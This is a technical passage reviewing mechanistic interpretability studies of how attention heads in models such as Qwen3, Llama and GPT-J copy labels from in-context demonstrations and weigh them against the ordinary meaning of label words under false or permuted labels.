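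Ye and colleagues describe a similar two-stage arrangement for sums whose answers are all one too high. At each answer, certain heads attend to the equals sign just before it, and later heads read the result when the model reaches the last equals sign. They suggest that the first set of heads records the difference between the answer the model computed and the one given in the prompt. That would be closer to the feature Halawi and colleagues had in mind, which encodes whether a demonstration is correct. Gao and Gao's prompts could hardly reveal such a feature, because the model has no prior basis for predicting "foo" after an otter.

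### Matching the query to the labels

At the end of the prompt, the model also needs the class of the query, which is "animal" for the query about foxes. In Qwen, two heads in layers 22 and 23 supply much of this information. Replacing the query with a sentence about food changes the margin by 1.33 nats, and patching only the outputs of these two heads reproduces 40% of that change. Random pairs of heads from the same layers reproduce less than 4%.

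The two heads act almost entirely by changing where later heads attend. When Gao and Gao held the attention queries of the later layers at their original values, more than 90% of the two heads' effect disappeared. The two heads' output does not resemble the class direction at the label tokens, and does not have to, because an attention head multiplies the residual stream at the query and at the label by different matrices before comparing them. In the other two models, more heads share the role of these two.

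About ninety heads in Qwen's upper layers then do the matching. Each of these "reader heads", as Gao and Gao call them, attends from the end of the prompt to labels whose keys match the query's class, and copies their values. In the example, a reader head attends to the two labels after the otter and the heron and copies "foo".

Because attention weights come from a softmax and must sum to one, the matching labels compete with everything else in the prompt. Much of the remaining attention goes to the very first position, which these heads use as an attention sink, a place for attention they don't spend on labels. If *N* is the number of demonstrations and *n* the number in the query's class, a reader's total attention to the matching labels should be

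m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S).

*L* is the head's attention score for a matching label before the softmax, and *S* is its score for the sink. Both are measured relative to the score for a non-matching label, which is set to zero and so adds e^0 = 1 to the denominator. *r* is the amount the rest of the text adds to the denominator.

In a head with *L* = 3, each matching label contributes about 20. We assume that the sink and the rest of the text together contribute 40.

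| Demonstrations | Classes | Matching labels | Calculation | Attention to matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 6 | 120 / (120 + 6 + 40) | 0.72 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 40 / (40 + 10 + 40) | 0.44 |
| 18 | 2 | 9 | 180 / (180 + 9 + 40) | 0.79 |

The first two results are close to what Gao and Gao measured in Qwen. The attention heads that focused most sharply on the matching labels put 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on them when there were two classes, and about 0.45 when there were six.

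They fitted the expression to each head on prompts with twelve demonstrations and two, three, four or six classes. It came within 0.1 of the measured attention for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. This test is lenient because each head has only four measurements and the fit can adjust two quantities (*L* and the sum of *r* and e^S). Many of the heads also put only a few hundredths of their attention on matching labels, so a prediction could be far off in relative terms and still fall within 0.1. A better test used the fitted values to predict attention in prompts with one demonstration per class, where the median error was 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

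The expression failed with eighteen demonstrations. Its median error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, above the limit of 0.07 that Gao and Gao had set for success. For more than 90% of heads, the expression predicted too much attention to matching labels. One reader put 0.18 of its attention on six matching labels and 0.19 on nine, whereas the expression predicted a rise to roughly 0.25. The sharpest readers in Qwen also put about 0.35 of their attention on the sink however many labels match, although the expression implies that this share should shrink as matches are added. Each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among the matching labels, however many there are, and Gao and Gao don't know why.

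This matters for false demonstrations because Halawi and colleagues used up to 40 of them and found that the accuracy gap widened as they added more. If a head's total attention to matching labels has already levelled off by then, the widening can't come simply from each head attending more strongly. The additional demonstrations might instead give the labels clearer keys or involve more heads.

### A signal that some label has repeated

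Most text is not a list of labelled examples, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. In Qwen, the readers attend to labels mainly when some label has already appeared twice. The model gives the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Qwen can retrieve a label that appears only once, as long as other labels in the prompt repeat.

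Gao and Gao traced this through the layers with pairs of prompts that differ only in whether labels repeat. When the last two labels of the example are changed to "vex" and "baz", so that every label appears once, one reader puts 0.91 of its attention on the sink.

The signal starts with sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 that attend from a label to earlier copies of the same token. Heads in layers 20 to 23 average this information over the label tokens and write the result at the end of the prompt, again along a single direction, which Gao and Gao call the gate. When they added the gate to prompts without repeated labels, the sink's attention score relative to a matching label fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats in the three readers they report, making the sink 6 to 38 times weaker relative to that label. Random directions of the same size changed this relative score by at most 0.2 nats.

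Parts of this route are still unexplained. Removing the sixteen heads eliminates only about half of the difference between the two kinds of prompt, and Gao and Gao don't know what causes the rest. When they removed the gate direction from the queries of twenty readers and left it everywhere else, this undid only a quarter to a third of the effect that adding the gate had on the margin, so most of that effect must reach the answer in other ways. Llama has a weaker gate and still predicts a label for 67% of prompts without repeats, compared with 10% in Qwen. In SmolLM3 and Llama, removing the repeat-detecting heads moved the gate in the expected direction, but Gao and Gao could not establish that this changes the answer.

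Gao and Gao also trained transformers with 3.4 million parameters on an artificial version of the task. When copying gave the right answer in every training prompt, the models learned to match and copy but developed no gate. They then changed the training so that copying never helped in prompts without repeated labels, and a gate appeared in all four runs that learned the task. This supports the idea that the gate keeps a model from copying where copying doesn't help.

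However, the gate does not protect against false labels. A prompt with permuted labels repeats them as often as a correct prompt does, so the gate should open equally for both.

### Removing readers and brakes

To test whether the model depends on the readers, Gao and Gao used one set of prompts to choose twenty of them, then mean-ablated those twenty on a new set. They did the same with 24 heads that have the opposite effect, which they call brake heads. These heads lower the probability of the most recent label. The controls are random, equally sized sets of heads from the same layers. All figures in the table come from prompts with twelve demonstrations.

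| Model | Heads removed | Change in margin (nats) | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3-4B | 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20 readers | −0.56 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24 brakes | +1.90 | +0.12 |

Qwen's margin on such prompts is about 0.7 nats. Removing twenty readers eliminates roughly all of it, and removing the brakes nearly triples it. Single heads matter far less, because no single head's output is large enough to produce the whole margin. Removing the most important reader in Qwen lowers the margin by 0.09 nats, and removing the strongest brake raises it by 0.13.

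Llama's result depends on prompt length. With six demonstrations, removing its twenty readers changed the margin by 0.06 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. In SmolLM3, removing twenty readers lowered the margin by 1.32 nats in prompts with four demonstrations, compared with 0.05 for random heads.

Patching gives another estimate of how much passes through the readers. Gao and Gao again replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class, then inserted only the outputs of twenty readers from the changed prompt into the original run. This reproduced about 60% of the change in Qwen, all of it in SmolLM3, and about half in Llama.

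When the labels are rare words such as "quil", about a quarter of the readers' effect on the prediction in Qwen passes through attention heads in the last six layers, about 40% passes through the MLPs there, and the rest reaches the logits directly. In Llama, the readers' effect reaches the logits without such a relay.

### Recent labels and earlier ones

The two dozen brake heads, whose removal makes the model better at the task, appear to correct a bias in the readers. Qwen's readers give higher attention scores to later labels. The last label scores 0.5 to 0.85 nats above the first, so, all else being equal, it gets about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention. Removing the brakes makes the model favour whichever label came last. When they are in place, the average margin doesn't depend on the order of the demonstrations, although reordering still moves the margin by more than a nat on half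 of the prompts.

Gao and Gao expected that training on prompts with many demonstrations, where a preference for the last label is harmful, would strengthen the brakes, but it didn't. After 400 steps of such training, removing the brakes raised the margin by 1.32 nats, compared with 1.44 nats after training on prompts with few demonstrations. What determines the brakes' strength is unknown.

Models' behaviour had already shown that they prefer recent labels. Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, traced part of this preference to attention. They studied GPT-J and Llama-7B on five sentence-classification datasets, with "foo" and "bar" as labels and two demonstrations for each. When they moved the two demonstrations of the query's class from the end of the prompt to the beginning, the heads that copy labels attended less to those labels. When they removed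 the influence of position from these heads' attention, some attention shifted back to earlier labels.

This only partly removed the sensitivity to order. The standard deviation of accuracy across orders fell by 23% in Llama-7B and 11% in GPT-J. Yu and Ananiadou attribute some of the remaining sensitivity to earlier layers, where the end of the prompt may already have received more information from nearby demonstrations than from distant ones.

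Induction heads differ in which earlier match they attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, repeated a line of Shakespeare seven times and recorded where a few induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B attended. One attended most to the latest repetition, another to the first, and a third about evenly to all of them. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it.

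If readers vary in the same way, the bias toward recent labels describes the group as a whole, and some readers may favor earlier labels. The scrambling result also matters for prompts that mix true and false labels, because a head that can give less weight to a misleading repetition might do the same for a demonstration that conflicts with the others. But Saanum and Schulz studied repeated words in one small model and measured only attention, so whether this affects copied labels remains to be tested.

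### Readers and false induction heads

The circuit gives a possible mechanism for each of the three properties that define a false induction head. A reader attends to labels. It is class-sensitive because it matches the query's class against the keys the writers stored, and it can promote the label because the value it copies carries the label's identity. In the worked example, which has twelve demonstrations and two classes, the head would get a prefix-matching score of (120 − 6) / 166 = 0.69, whether the labels are correct or permuted.

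GPT-J's five heads match Qwen's readers less closely on the output side. Halawi and colleagues decoded each head's output directly into logits. In Qwen, heads in the last six layers directly contribute most of the margin, 0.66 nats, while all the attention in the readers' layers contributes 0.14. A reader can therefore be important and still score low on a direct test, because later components turn its output into a label. GPT-J's five heads scored high on such a test, so they may resemble Qwen's late heads as much as its readers, or they may do both jobs.

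Some of the upper-layer heads that lower a label's score ("brakes") also attend to the matching labels, so a search based only on attention could pick up a brake along with the heads that copy labels. Halawi and colleagues' check of the heads' outputs makes it unlikely that most of their five heads are brakes, but they report only the average for the five.

Nobody has shown that the five heads in GPT-J are readers in Gao and Gao's sense. Halawi and colleagues didn't analyse keys or values. Yu and Ananiadou did this in the same model for twelve heads, which they selected by their effect on the answer. Six of these mainly support "foo" and six "bar". In the "foo" heads, the values at "foo" tokens clearly favour "foo", while the values at "bar" tokens favour neither label by much. It is not known whether any of the twelve are among the earlier five.

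Their results also fit Gao and Gao's account less well than they first appear to. Zeroing the six "foo" heads in GPT-J cut accuracy from 81.4% to 10.6% on prompts whose answer was "foo", but raised it from 94.1% to 99.9% on prompts whose answer was "bar". Without these heads the model answered "bar" almost every time, so the heads supply one particular label and don't do the whole lookup. In the main prompts, the correct label was always the one on the last two demonstrations, so a head that merely favoured recent labels would have appeared to match on class.

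Gao and Gao's two kinds of swap would show whether the five heads in GPT-J are readers. If they are, changing the class of a sentence should change the keys at the label tokens and therefore where the heads attend, and exchanging the labels should change the values and therefore what the heads copy.

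## Why correct prompts survive the removal: copied labels against word meaning

Removing the five label-copying heads in GPT-J raised accuracy with permuted labels by about 8 points but lowered accuracy with correct labels by only 1.3. The two changes should have been about the same size, because the heads copy labels whether or not the labels are true, and so should copy right answers from correct demonstrations.

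Removing all 192 late heads lowered GPT-J's score on correct prompts by only about one point, so anything that replaces their copying would have to come from earlier layers or from something other than copying. The meaning of the label words is the more likely source. A correct prompt supports the right answer in two ways, because its demonstrations pair favourable reviews with "Positive" and because the word "Positive" already means favourable. When the labels are permuted, the demonstrations and the word meanings support different answers.

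### Splitting the margin

Gao and Gao measured the two influences in their three models. They wrote 96 prompts, each with twelve demonstrations of a distinction such as animals versus food or English versus Spanish. One version of each prompt used the classes' own words as labels. Another swapped the two words, so that "food" might follow a sentence about an otter. For both versions, they calculated the margin by counting the label used in the demonstrations as correct, so a positive margin on a swapped prompt means that the model favours the label that is false by its ordinary meaning.

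Let R, the demonstration part, be the share of the margin that depends on which label the prompt teaches, and let P, the meaning part, be the share that depends on what the label words ordinarily mean. Then

margin with correct labels = R + P,

margin with exchanged labels = R − P.

The demonstration part, R, is half the sum of the two margins, and the meaning part, P, is half their difference. In Qwen3-4B the margins average 5.40 and 0.35 nats, so R is 2.87 nats and P is 2.52. The two parts are also similar in size in SmolLM3 and Llama-3.2-3B.

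Suppose that removing some copying heads halves the demonstration part, from 2.87 to 1.44, and leaves the meaning part unchanged. To calculate accuracy from the margins, we also need to know how much they vary between prompts. For the last two columns of the table, we assume that the margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 nats, chosen only for illustration.

| Labels in the prompt | Margin, intact | Margin, R halved | True answers, intact | True answers, R halved |
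|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5.40 | 3.96 | 99.7% | 97.6% |
| Exchanged | 0.35 | −1.08 | 43.1% | 70.5% |

Both margins fall by the same 1.44 nats. On correct prompts, the true label is still ahead, at odds of about 52 to 1. On exchanged prompts, copied labels and word meaning had almost equal influence, so the same drop puts the true label back ahead on average. Accuracy falls by 2 points on correct prompts and rises by about 27 on exchanged prompts. Correct prompts seem to survive because accuracy depends only on which label is ahead.

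All this is inferred from Gao and Gao's figures rather than from an experiment on the five heads. Gao and Gao didn't halve the demonstration part, and there is no known measurement of the two parts in GPT-J.

Unlike in the example, many of GPT-J's answers can't have had a wide margin, because its accuracy with correct demonstrations was only 65.5%. The explanation can also cover close calls if both influences depend on how the model has classified the query. If GPT-J misclassifies a favourable review as unfavourable, the meaning of the words favours "Negative", and a class-matching head attends to the labels of unfavourable reviews, which are also "Negative" when the demonstrations are correct. The two influences then agree even though the model is wrong, so weakening one of them lowers the model's confidence but rarely changes its answer.

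The late layers may also add little on correct prompts. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets even when the demonstrations were correct. They found this surprising, and it fits poorly with their average curves, which keep rising after that layer.

Correct prompts lose their protection when the labels are meaningless, as expected if word meaning provides it. With labels such as "foo" and "bar", removing twenty reader heads eliminated roughly all of Qwen's margin on prompts whose demonstrations were perfectly consistent. Yu and Ananiadou found similar damage in GPT-J after removing six "foo" heads, although those heads favoured one particular label. A direct test would be to repeat the five-head removal in GPT-J with arbitrary labels and check whether accuracy drops.

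### Where the meaning part comes from

R and P come from adding and subtracting two margins, which can't show that two separate mechanisms produced those margins. Suppose demonstrations contribute 3.5 nats when their labels are true but only 2.25 when the labels are exchanged, and word meaning contributes 1.9 in both cases. The margins are then 3.5 + 1.9 = 5.4 and 2.25 − 1.9 = 0.35, as in Qwen. The calculation would still give 2.87 for demonstrations and 2.52 for word meaning, because it would count some of the demonstrations' influence as word meaning.

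Cho and colleagues found that a wrong label weakens the representation of a text's class at the label token, so a head that matches on class should respond less strongly to swapped labels. The size of this effect in Qwen is unknown.

Gao and Gao argue that the effect of word meaning does not run through the copying circuit. Part of their evidence is that removing the MLPs other than the late ones in their circuit reduced the margin by 3.8 nats with meaningful labels and only 1.1 nats with arbitrary symbols. But if both figures are for Qwen3-4B, whose margins on these prompts started at 5.40 and 1.62, the removal eliminated about 70% of the margin with meaningful labels and 68% with arbitrary symbols. That looks more like general damage than a specific loss of word meaning.

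A better test keeps a set of heads and replaces the output of all the others at the end of the prompt. Gao and Gao kept 189 heads in Qwen, including its readers and brakes, and set the rest to their average outputs. The meaning part rose by 2.8 nats, so it doesn't depend on the replaced heads, which had been lowering it on balance.

The meaning part does seem to depend on some of the 189 heads, however. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, keeping those heads preserved the entire meaning part, while keeping 189 random heads from the same layers instead removed 5.98 of its 6.75 nats. One plausible reason is that the 189 include the heads that compute the query's class, which the model needs both to find matching labels and to determine which word fits the query. The meaning part may therefore bypass the readers but still rely on other parts of the circuit. Removing only the readers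 on prompts with meaningful labels would test this. If the two parts are separate, R should fall and P should stay the same.

Halawi and colleagues' control with the labels "A" and "B" gives some evidence about when word meaning matters. GPT-J's early layers beat chance only with the ordinary label words, so they contributed mostly word meaning to that task. The later layers still moved toward the demonstrated labels when these were letters, but neither letter is a false name for a favourable review. A decline in accuracy with permuted letters therefore means only that the model has learned the prompt's convention and the experimenter scores it against the other one.

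The control therefore supports the view that the meaning part appears first and the demonstration part later overtakes it. But it covers only one dataset, and the order may differ elsewhere. Gao and Gao describe the meaning part as entering through the last layers of their models, whereas in GPT-J it is already visible with the logit lens in the middle layers.

### Why larger models follow exchanged labels

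The balance between the two parts also bears on an older finding about model size. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei et al. (2023) flipped the labels in six two-class tasks and gave models 16 demonstrations per class. They scored answers by the ordinary meaning of the labels, so when every label was flipped, a model that followed the demonstrations perfectly would get 0%. In that setting, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%. Small models changed little, and even the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, fell only to about the level of guessing.

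Accuracy should be near the level of guessing when the demonstration part and the meaning part are about equal. GPT-J's average with permuted labels is at that level, so the large accuracy gap in this six-billion-parameter model doesn't contradict Lu and colleagues. The gap shows that the demonstrations can cancel the meaning of the words, but the largest gains for the false label occur only when the demonstration part clearly exceeds the meaning part.

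Gao and Gao traced this balance through four sizes of Qwen3. All figures in the table are in nats, except the model sizes.

| Parameters | Correct labels | Exchanged labels | Demonstration part | Meaning part | Held down by brakes on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.73 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 | 2.06 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 | 3.61 |
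| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.03 |

Both parts grow with model size, but the demonstration part grows faster. When labels are exchanged, the smallest model is almost exactly balanced, while the largest favors the demonstrated label by odds of nearly 3 to 1. Lu and colleagues called the ability to override word meaning emergent because it appeared only in their large models. Gao and Gao found readers and brakes at every size they tested, which suggests that existing components change in strength and no new ones are needed.

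Removing copying heads restores the true label on exchanged prompts only if R falls below P. This requires removing about 12% of the demonstration part in the 4-billion-parameter model and about 27% in the 8-billion-parameter model. If the trend continues, the same proportional reduction in copying will restore fewer true answers in larger models.

The table's last column covers heads whose removal raises the meaning part, which Gao and Gao call brakes on word meaning. These are not simply the brakes that lower the most recent label. At eight billion parameters, 74 heads count as brakes on word meaning, but only 32 raise the overall margin when removed. Gao and Gao identify the combined effect of the brakes on meaning as the quantity that rises with the exchanged-label margin. They conclude that larger models follow exchanged labels partly because stronger brakes suppress word meaning.

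Their numbers give only weak support for that conclusion. The readers' combined effect also rises with each increase in model size, and four sizes are too few to separate the influence of two quantities that both grow. The brakes' effect also has to be compared with the size of the meaning part they suppress. If the effects of single heads added up, removing all the brakes in the smallest model would raise the meaning part from 1.10 to 2.83 nats, so the brakes suppress 61% of what it would be without them. The shares in the larger models are 57%, 59% and 59%. On this rough calculation, the brakes' effect grows about in proportion to the meaning part, and the growth of the demonstration part accounts for the shift.

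The number of heads that act as brakes on meaning rises from 23 to 74, but Gao and Gao also screened more heads in the larger models. They screened 288 in each of the two smaller models and 640 in each of the two larger ones. The brakes made up about 8% of the screened heads in the first three models and 12% in the largest.

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Why Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently?*, offer a theoretical explanation that doesn't require a mechanism for suppressing copying. They represent model size by the rank of the attention matrices that produce queries and keys, which is roughly the number of independent features that attention can compare. In their analysis, larger models are more easily distracted by noise in the demonstrations than smaller ones.

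A more recent result seems to conflict with the Qwen series. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight classification tasks. With inverted labels, the models' "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. He concludes that, at this scale, demonstrations adjust how a model uses labels' existing meanings but can't reverse those meanings.

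The override rate must require more than occasional matches with the inverted label, because a model guessing between two labels would match it half the time, and Krishna Kumar reports that agreement with the demonstrations increases at the expense of accuracy. His result is therefore compatible with a moderate average preference for exchanged labels, such as Qwen's, but it conflicts with any claim that an 8-billion-parameter model has reliably learned the new convention. Gao and Gao's prompts also use short sentences and easily recognised classes, which probably favours the demonstrations.

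### What further training changes

Most people use models that were trained further after pretraining, often on tasks phrased as instructions. Lu and colleagues compared PaLM with Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned counterpart. Instruction tuning made the models better at learning arbitrary labels (the 8-billion-parameter version gained 9.6 points) but worse at following flipped ones. Flan-PaLM never scored clearly below chance, even when every label was flipped.

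In the instruction-tuned Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao measured a demonstration part of 7.30 nats and a meaning part of 6.75 nats. Both are more than two and a half times as large as in the base model, although Gao and Gao had predicted that only the meaning part would rise. The two parts add up to a margin of about 14 nats when the labels are correct, but they oppose each other when the labels are exchanged, which leaves a margin of only 0.55 nats.

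Such a large increase in both parts need not change many answers. If training multiplied every margin by 2.6, the model would become far more confident but give the same answers as before. The ratio of the meaning part to the demonstration part rose from 0.88 to 0.92. Lu and colleagues found a shift in the same direction, but this one is small compared with the uncertainty in the two measurements. The base model's 189 heads still carried 79% of the demonstration part after tuning. In this one model, instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the effects of both copied labels and word meaning without resolving the conflict between them.

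Other kinds of training can change the balance. Google Research's *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* describes fine-tuning Flan-PaLM on tasks whose natural labels had been replaced by arbitrary symbols. The models became much better at following flipped labels. Because the symbols' meanings don't help with the task, a model can succeed in this training only by using how the prompt pairs inputs with labels. This should strengthen the demonstration part relative to the meaning part, although the experiment measured only behaviour and neither part directly.

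### Do suppressing heads oppose falsehood or copying?

Since some heads promote copied labels and others suppress them, one might hope that the suppressing heads respond to false information in particular. Research on factual statements has tested this idea more directly than research on classification. A typical prompt contains a false statement and then the beginning of the same sentence:

```
Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian.
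The official language of Australia is
```

When a prompt includes a false statement, a model can copy "Indonesian" from that statement or recall the correct answer, "English". Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated and extended earlier experiments on such prompts with GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. They used 10,000 prompts per model, all built from facts that the model could complete correctly without the false statement.

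The earlier work had identified a few heads that favour the fact, including two in GPT-2, in the last two of its twelve layers. Campregher and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word by a factor α. With α = 1, which changes nothing, GPT-2 gave the fact for 412 of the 10,000 prompts. The number rose to 5,032 with α = 5 and 5,274 with α = 10, but fell to 70 with α = 100, as the model began to produce other words. When they moderately strengthened random heads from the same layers, the model still copied the false word in most cases.

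These heads could suppress words that the model treats as false, or they could suppress any word the model would otherwise copy from the prompt. To distinguish the two, Campregher and colleagues put the true answer into the first sentence, so that copying and recall gave the same answer. Heads that suppress only false words should not reduce accuracy in this test. But as α rose to 10, the share of correct answers fell below 70% for both GPT-2 and Pythia. Pythia mostly replaced the right answer with "the" or "also". The heads suppress copying in general, which had favoured the fact only because the copied word was false.

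Even the recovered facts were partly copied from the prompt. In 62% of GPT-2's prompts, the answer appears within the subject of the sentence, as "Microsoft" does in the name of a Microsoft product. With α = 10, GPT-2 gave the fact for 71% of those prompts. For the rest, it gave the fact 23% of the time and an answer that was neither the fact nor the false word 45% of the time. Blocking one copied answer therefore doesn't ensure that a model recalls the right one. Pythia depended less on having the answer in the subject, and its share of facts on prompts without it there rose from about 30% to 40%.

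Rephrasing only the first sentence, as "Consider Australia. Its official language is ...", raised the number of GPT-2's factual answers from 412 to 2,186 without any change to the heads. A head's effect can also depend on the topic. One head in Pythia promotes the false word when the answer is a place and the fact when the answer is a language. Its average effect over all prompts is close to zero, so a search based on averages would miss it.

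Classification labels differ from facts, so the heads in Qwen that suppress word meaning need not work in the same way. But they can't be detectors of falsehood, because removing them raises the model's preference for the true word. In the intact model, they lower that preference even when the demonstrations are wrong.

### Conflicts without a meaning to fall back on

In all the conflicts so far, the model had a source of right answers outside the demonstrations. Jiao and colleagues removed that source in two tasks. In one, the model must infer whether an unknown operator in an arithmetic problem means addition, multiplication or something else. In the other, invented phrases stand for real ones ("blimontar glemorax" means "red hat"). Without demonstrations, the four models they tested do no better than chance, so the meaning part should be close to zero.

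They then gave one demonstration the wrong rule and left all the others correct. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average and by as much as 58, and it still fell when the prompt had seven correct demonstrations and only one corrupted one. When the corruption changed Qwen3-4B's answer about the operator from right to wrong, the new answer followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time.

One demonstration in eight can have this effect partly because attention doesn't weigh demonstrations equally. In a simple vote among copied labels, it would lose. Jiao and colleagues found what they call vulnerability heads in the early and middle layers. These heads attend strongly to certain positions and change their output when the demonstration there is corrupted. In the late layers they found susceptible heads, whose support for the correct rule over the corrupted one drops the most when the corruption appears.

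Removing either kind helped, but not consistently. In Llama-3.2-3B, removing five vulnerability heads changed nothing, removing eight improved accuracy under corruption by 11%, and removing ten improved it by 8%. These are relative improvements, so an 11% gain from an accuracy of 50% is 5.5 points. In Qwen3-4B, removing five or ten heads of either kind never improved accuracy by more than 2%. Removing five random heads reduced accuracy slightly, and removing ten reduced it by 4% to 5%.

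Late heads again transferred better between tasks. In Qwen3-4B, the operator and invented-phrase tasks shared 10 of their top 20 susceptible heads, compared with 4 of their top 20 vulnerability heads. Removing the ten most susceptible heads for invented phrases improved performance on the operator task by 3.8% on average across the models.

The two tasks can also test the explanation for GPT-J. The model can't use word meaning to answer them, so when every demonstration is correct, its answers depend entirely on what it takes from the demonstrations. If a susceptible head copies whatever rule the demonstrations follow, removing it should lower accuracy on these prompts, whereas removing GPT-J's five heads barely lowered accuracy on correct prompts.

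## Are a few heads responsible? Tests in other models and tasks

In a preprint of May 2026, Liu tested what happens when all the demonstrations carry the same wrong label. For example, eight demonstrations might all be labelled "cat" before a query that describes a dog. The table shows how often, in per cent, each of six models gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat".

| Model | All eight labels "cat" | Balanced labels |
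|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0 | 53 |
| Pythia-1B | 0 | 56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0 | 51 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 86 |

Liu repeated the test in three models, using labels for sentiment, temperature and size, and accuracy stayed below 15% every time. With four possible labels instead of two, accuracy fell from 78–92% to zero.

These figures count only queries whose correct label is missing from the demonstrations, so a model that always answered "cat" would score 0% here even though it would label every cat correctly. With balanced labels, four of the six models score between 51% and 60%, so when their accuracy collapses, they go from nearly guessing to always repeating the only label in the prompt.

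When labels are permuted, a head must attend selectively to promote the false answer, because only the demonstrations of the query's class have that answer as their label. When every label is "cat", a head that spreads its attention evenly over the labels promotes "cat" just as strongly as a selective one. A head that attends only to the latest label would do equally well. Position had a large effect in Liu's tests, where one correct demonstration raised accuracy from 0% to 100% in the last of the eight places but had no effect in the first. Liu's prompts can therefore involve any head that copies labels, including many that would fail Halawi and colleagues' test for class sensitivity.

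The two studies also score answers differently. Halawi and colleagues used calibrated accuracy, which discounts a preference for one label that is the same on every query. Liu mostly used plain accuracy but also tried contextual calibration, which measures the model's preference on an empty input such as "N/A" and corrects for it. In Pythia-1B, this raised accuracy on the dog queries from 0% to 60%. Liu attributes the missing 40 points to a remaining effect of the labels, but 60% is about what the model achieved with balanced labels. Most of the collapse on this task therefore seems to come from a general preference for "cat". Accuracy on a task involving negation stayed at 0% after calibration, so a general preference for one label doesn't explain every case.

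The test sets are small, with ten items per class in each task, and the repeated runs mostly reorder the same pool of eight demonstrations. Pythia-1B's accuracy with balanced labels varied by 35 points in either direction between orderings. An effect as large as a fall to zero is convincing even with so few items, but the finer percentages that follow depend on which items and demonstrations Liu chose.

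### Enough to restore the answer

To locate the effect in Pythia-1B, Liu used activation patching. For each query, Liu recorded the attention output at the final position when the labels were balanced and correct, then inserted it into the run where every label was "cat". Patching three of the sixteen layers raised the probability of "dog" from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 of the balanced prompt. Liu tried all 560 ways of choosing three layers, and on average they recovered only 18% of the gap, so the recovery depends on which layers are patched.

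Liu then patched single heads, adding them in order of their individual effects.

| Heads patched, of 128 | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 39.1% |
| 4 | 87.6% |
| 8 | 129.8% |

The best head recovers 16.7% alone, so four heads with additive effects could recover at most 67%. Liu describes the excess as super-additive, but it may come from measuring the effect in probabilities. Heads add to logits, and the same increase in logits raises a probability more near one half than near zero. If the gap for these patches also runs from 0.048 to 0.443, the log-odds of "dog" rise by 0.94 with the first head, 0.68 with the second and 0.94 with the next two together. On that scale, each additional head contributes less than the one before, and the first closes about a third of the gap.

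In the opposite test, Liu zeroed the two heads whose outputs most directly favoured "cat" over "dog", but the probability of "dog" stayed near zero and accuracy with balanced labels fell. Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient to restore the answer but not necessary for the failure.

However, only one of those two heads is among the four in the patching result. Liu writes in the discussion that the four heads were removed, but the results section reports removing the two. The patching and removal results therefore involve different sets of heads, and zeroing the same four would be the proper test.

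### Sufficient but not necessary

Even with identical sets, patching and zeroing could disagree, because patching does more than remove a head's contribution. It replaces that contribution with one from a prompt that contains correctly labelled dogs. Suppose four heads add 3 to the logit of whichever label they copy, and the rest of the model gives "cat" a logit of 2, "dog" 0, and all other words together 2:

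| What the four heads do | "cat" | "dog" | Other words | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy "cat" | 5 | 0 | 2 | 0.6% |
| Nothing (zeroed) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Copy "dog" (patched) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 58% |

Zeroing the four heads removes support for "cat" without adding any for "dog", so "dog" remains improbable. Patching them makes "dog" the most probable answer. In the same model, then, these heads are sufficient by the patching test but appear unnecessary by the zeroing test.

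A second possible reason is redundancy. If thirty heads copy "cat" and an experimenter removes four, the other twenty-six may still be enough to produce that answer, even though all thirty contributed to it.

Liu suggests that the reason is self-repair, in which other components change their output when a head is removed and so make up for part of the loss. The heads that lower the logits of copied labels could do this. Suppose copying heads add 3 to the logit of "cat", and the opposing heads subtract a third of whatever was copied, leaving 2. If copying heads that contribute 1 of the 3 are removed, the rest add 2, the opposing heads subtract only 0.67, and 1.33 remains. The logit therefore falls by 0.67 instead of 1. LayerNorm can have a similar effect, because removing a large output shrinks the whole vector and rescaling then enlarges what is left.

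Liu didn't measure whether this happens in Pythia-1B. An experimenter could distinguish self-repair from redundancy alone by recording the other heads' outputs before and after the removal, because only self-repair changes them.

Gao and Gao measured one such response in Qwen3-4B. Patching the two heads that supply the query's class moved the margin by 0.53 nats. When they also held the late MLPs at their original values, the same patch moved it by 0.66 nats, so the late MLPs had cancelled about a fifth of the change. This compensation was only partial, but it shows that an intervention on a few heads can understate what those heads contribute.

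### Copying from several labels at once

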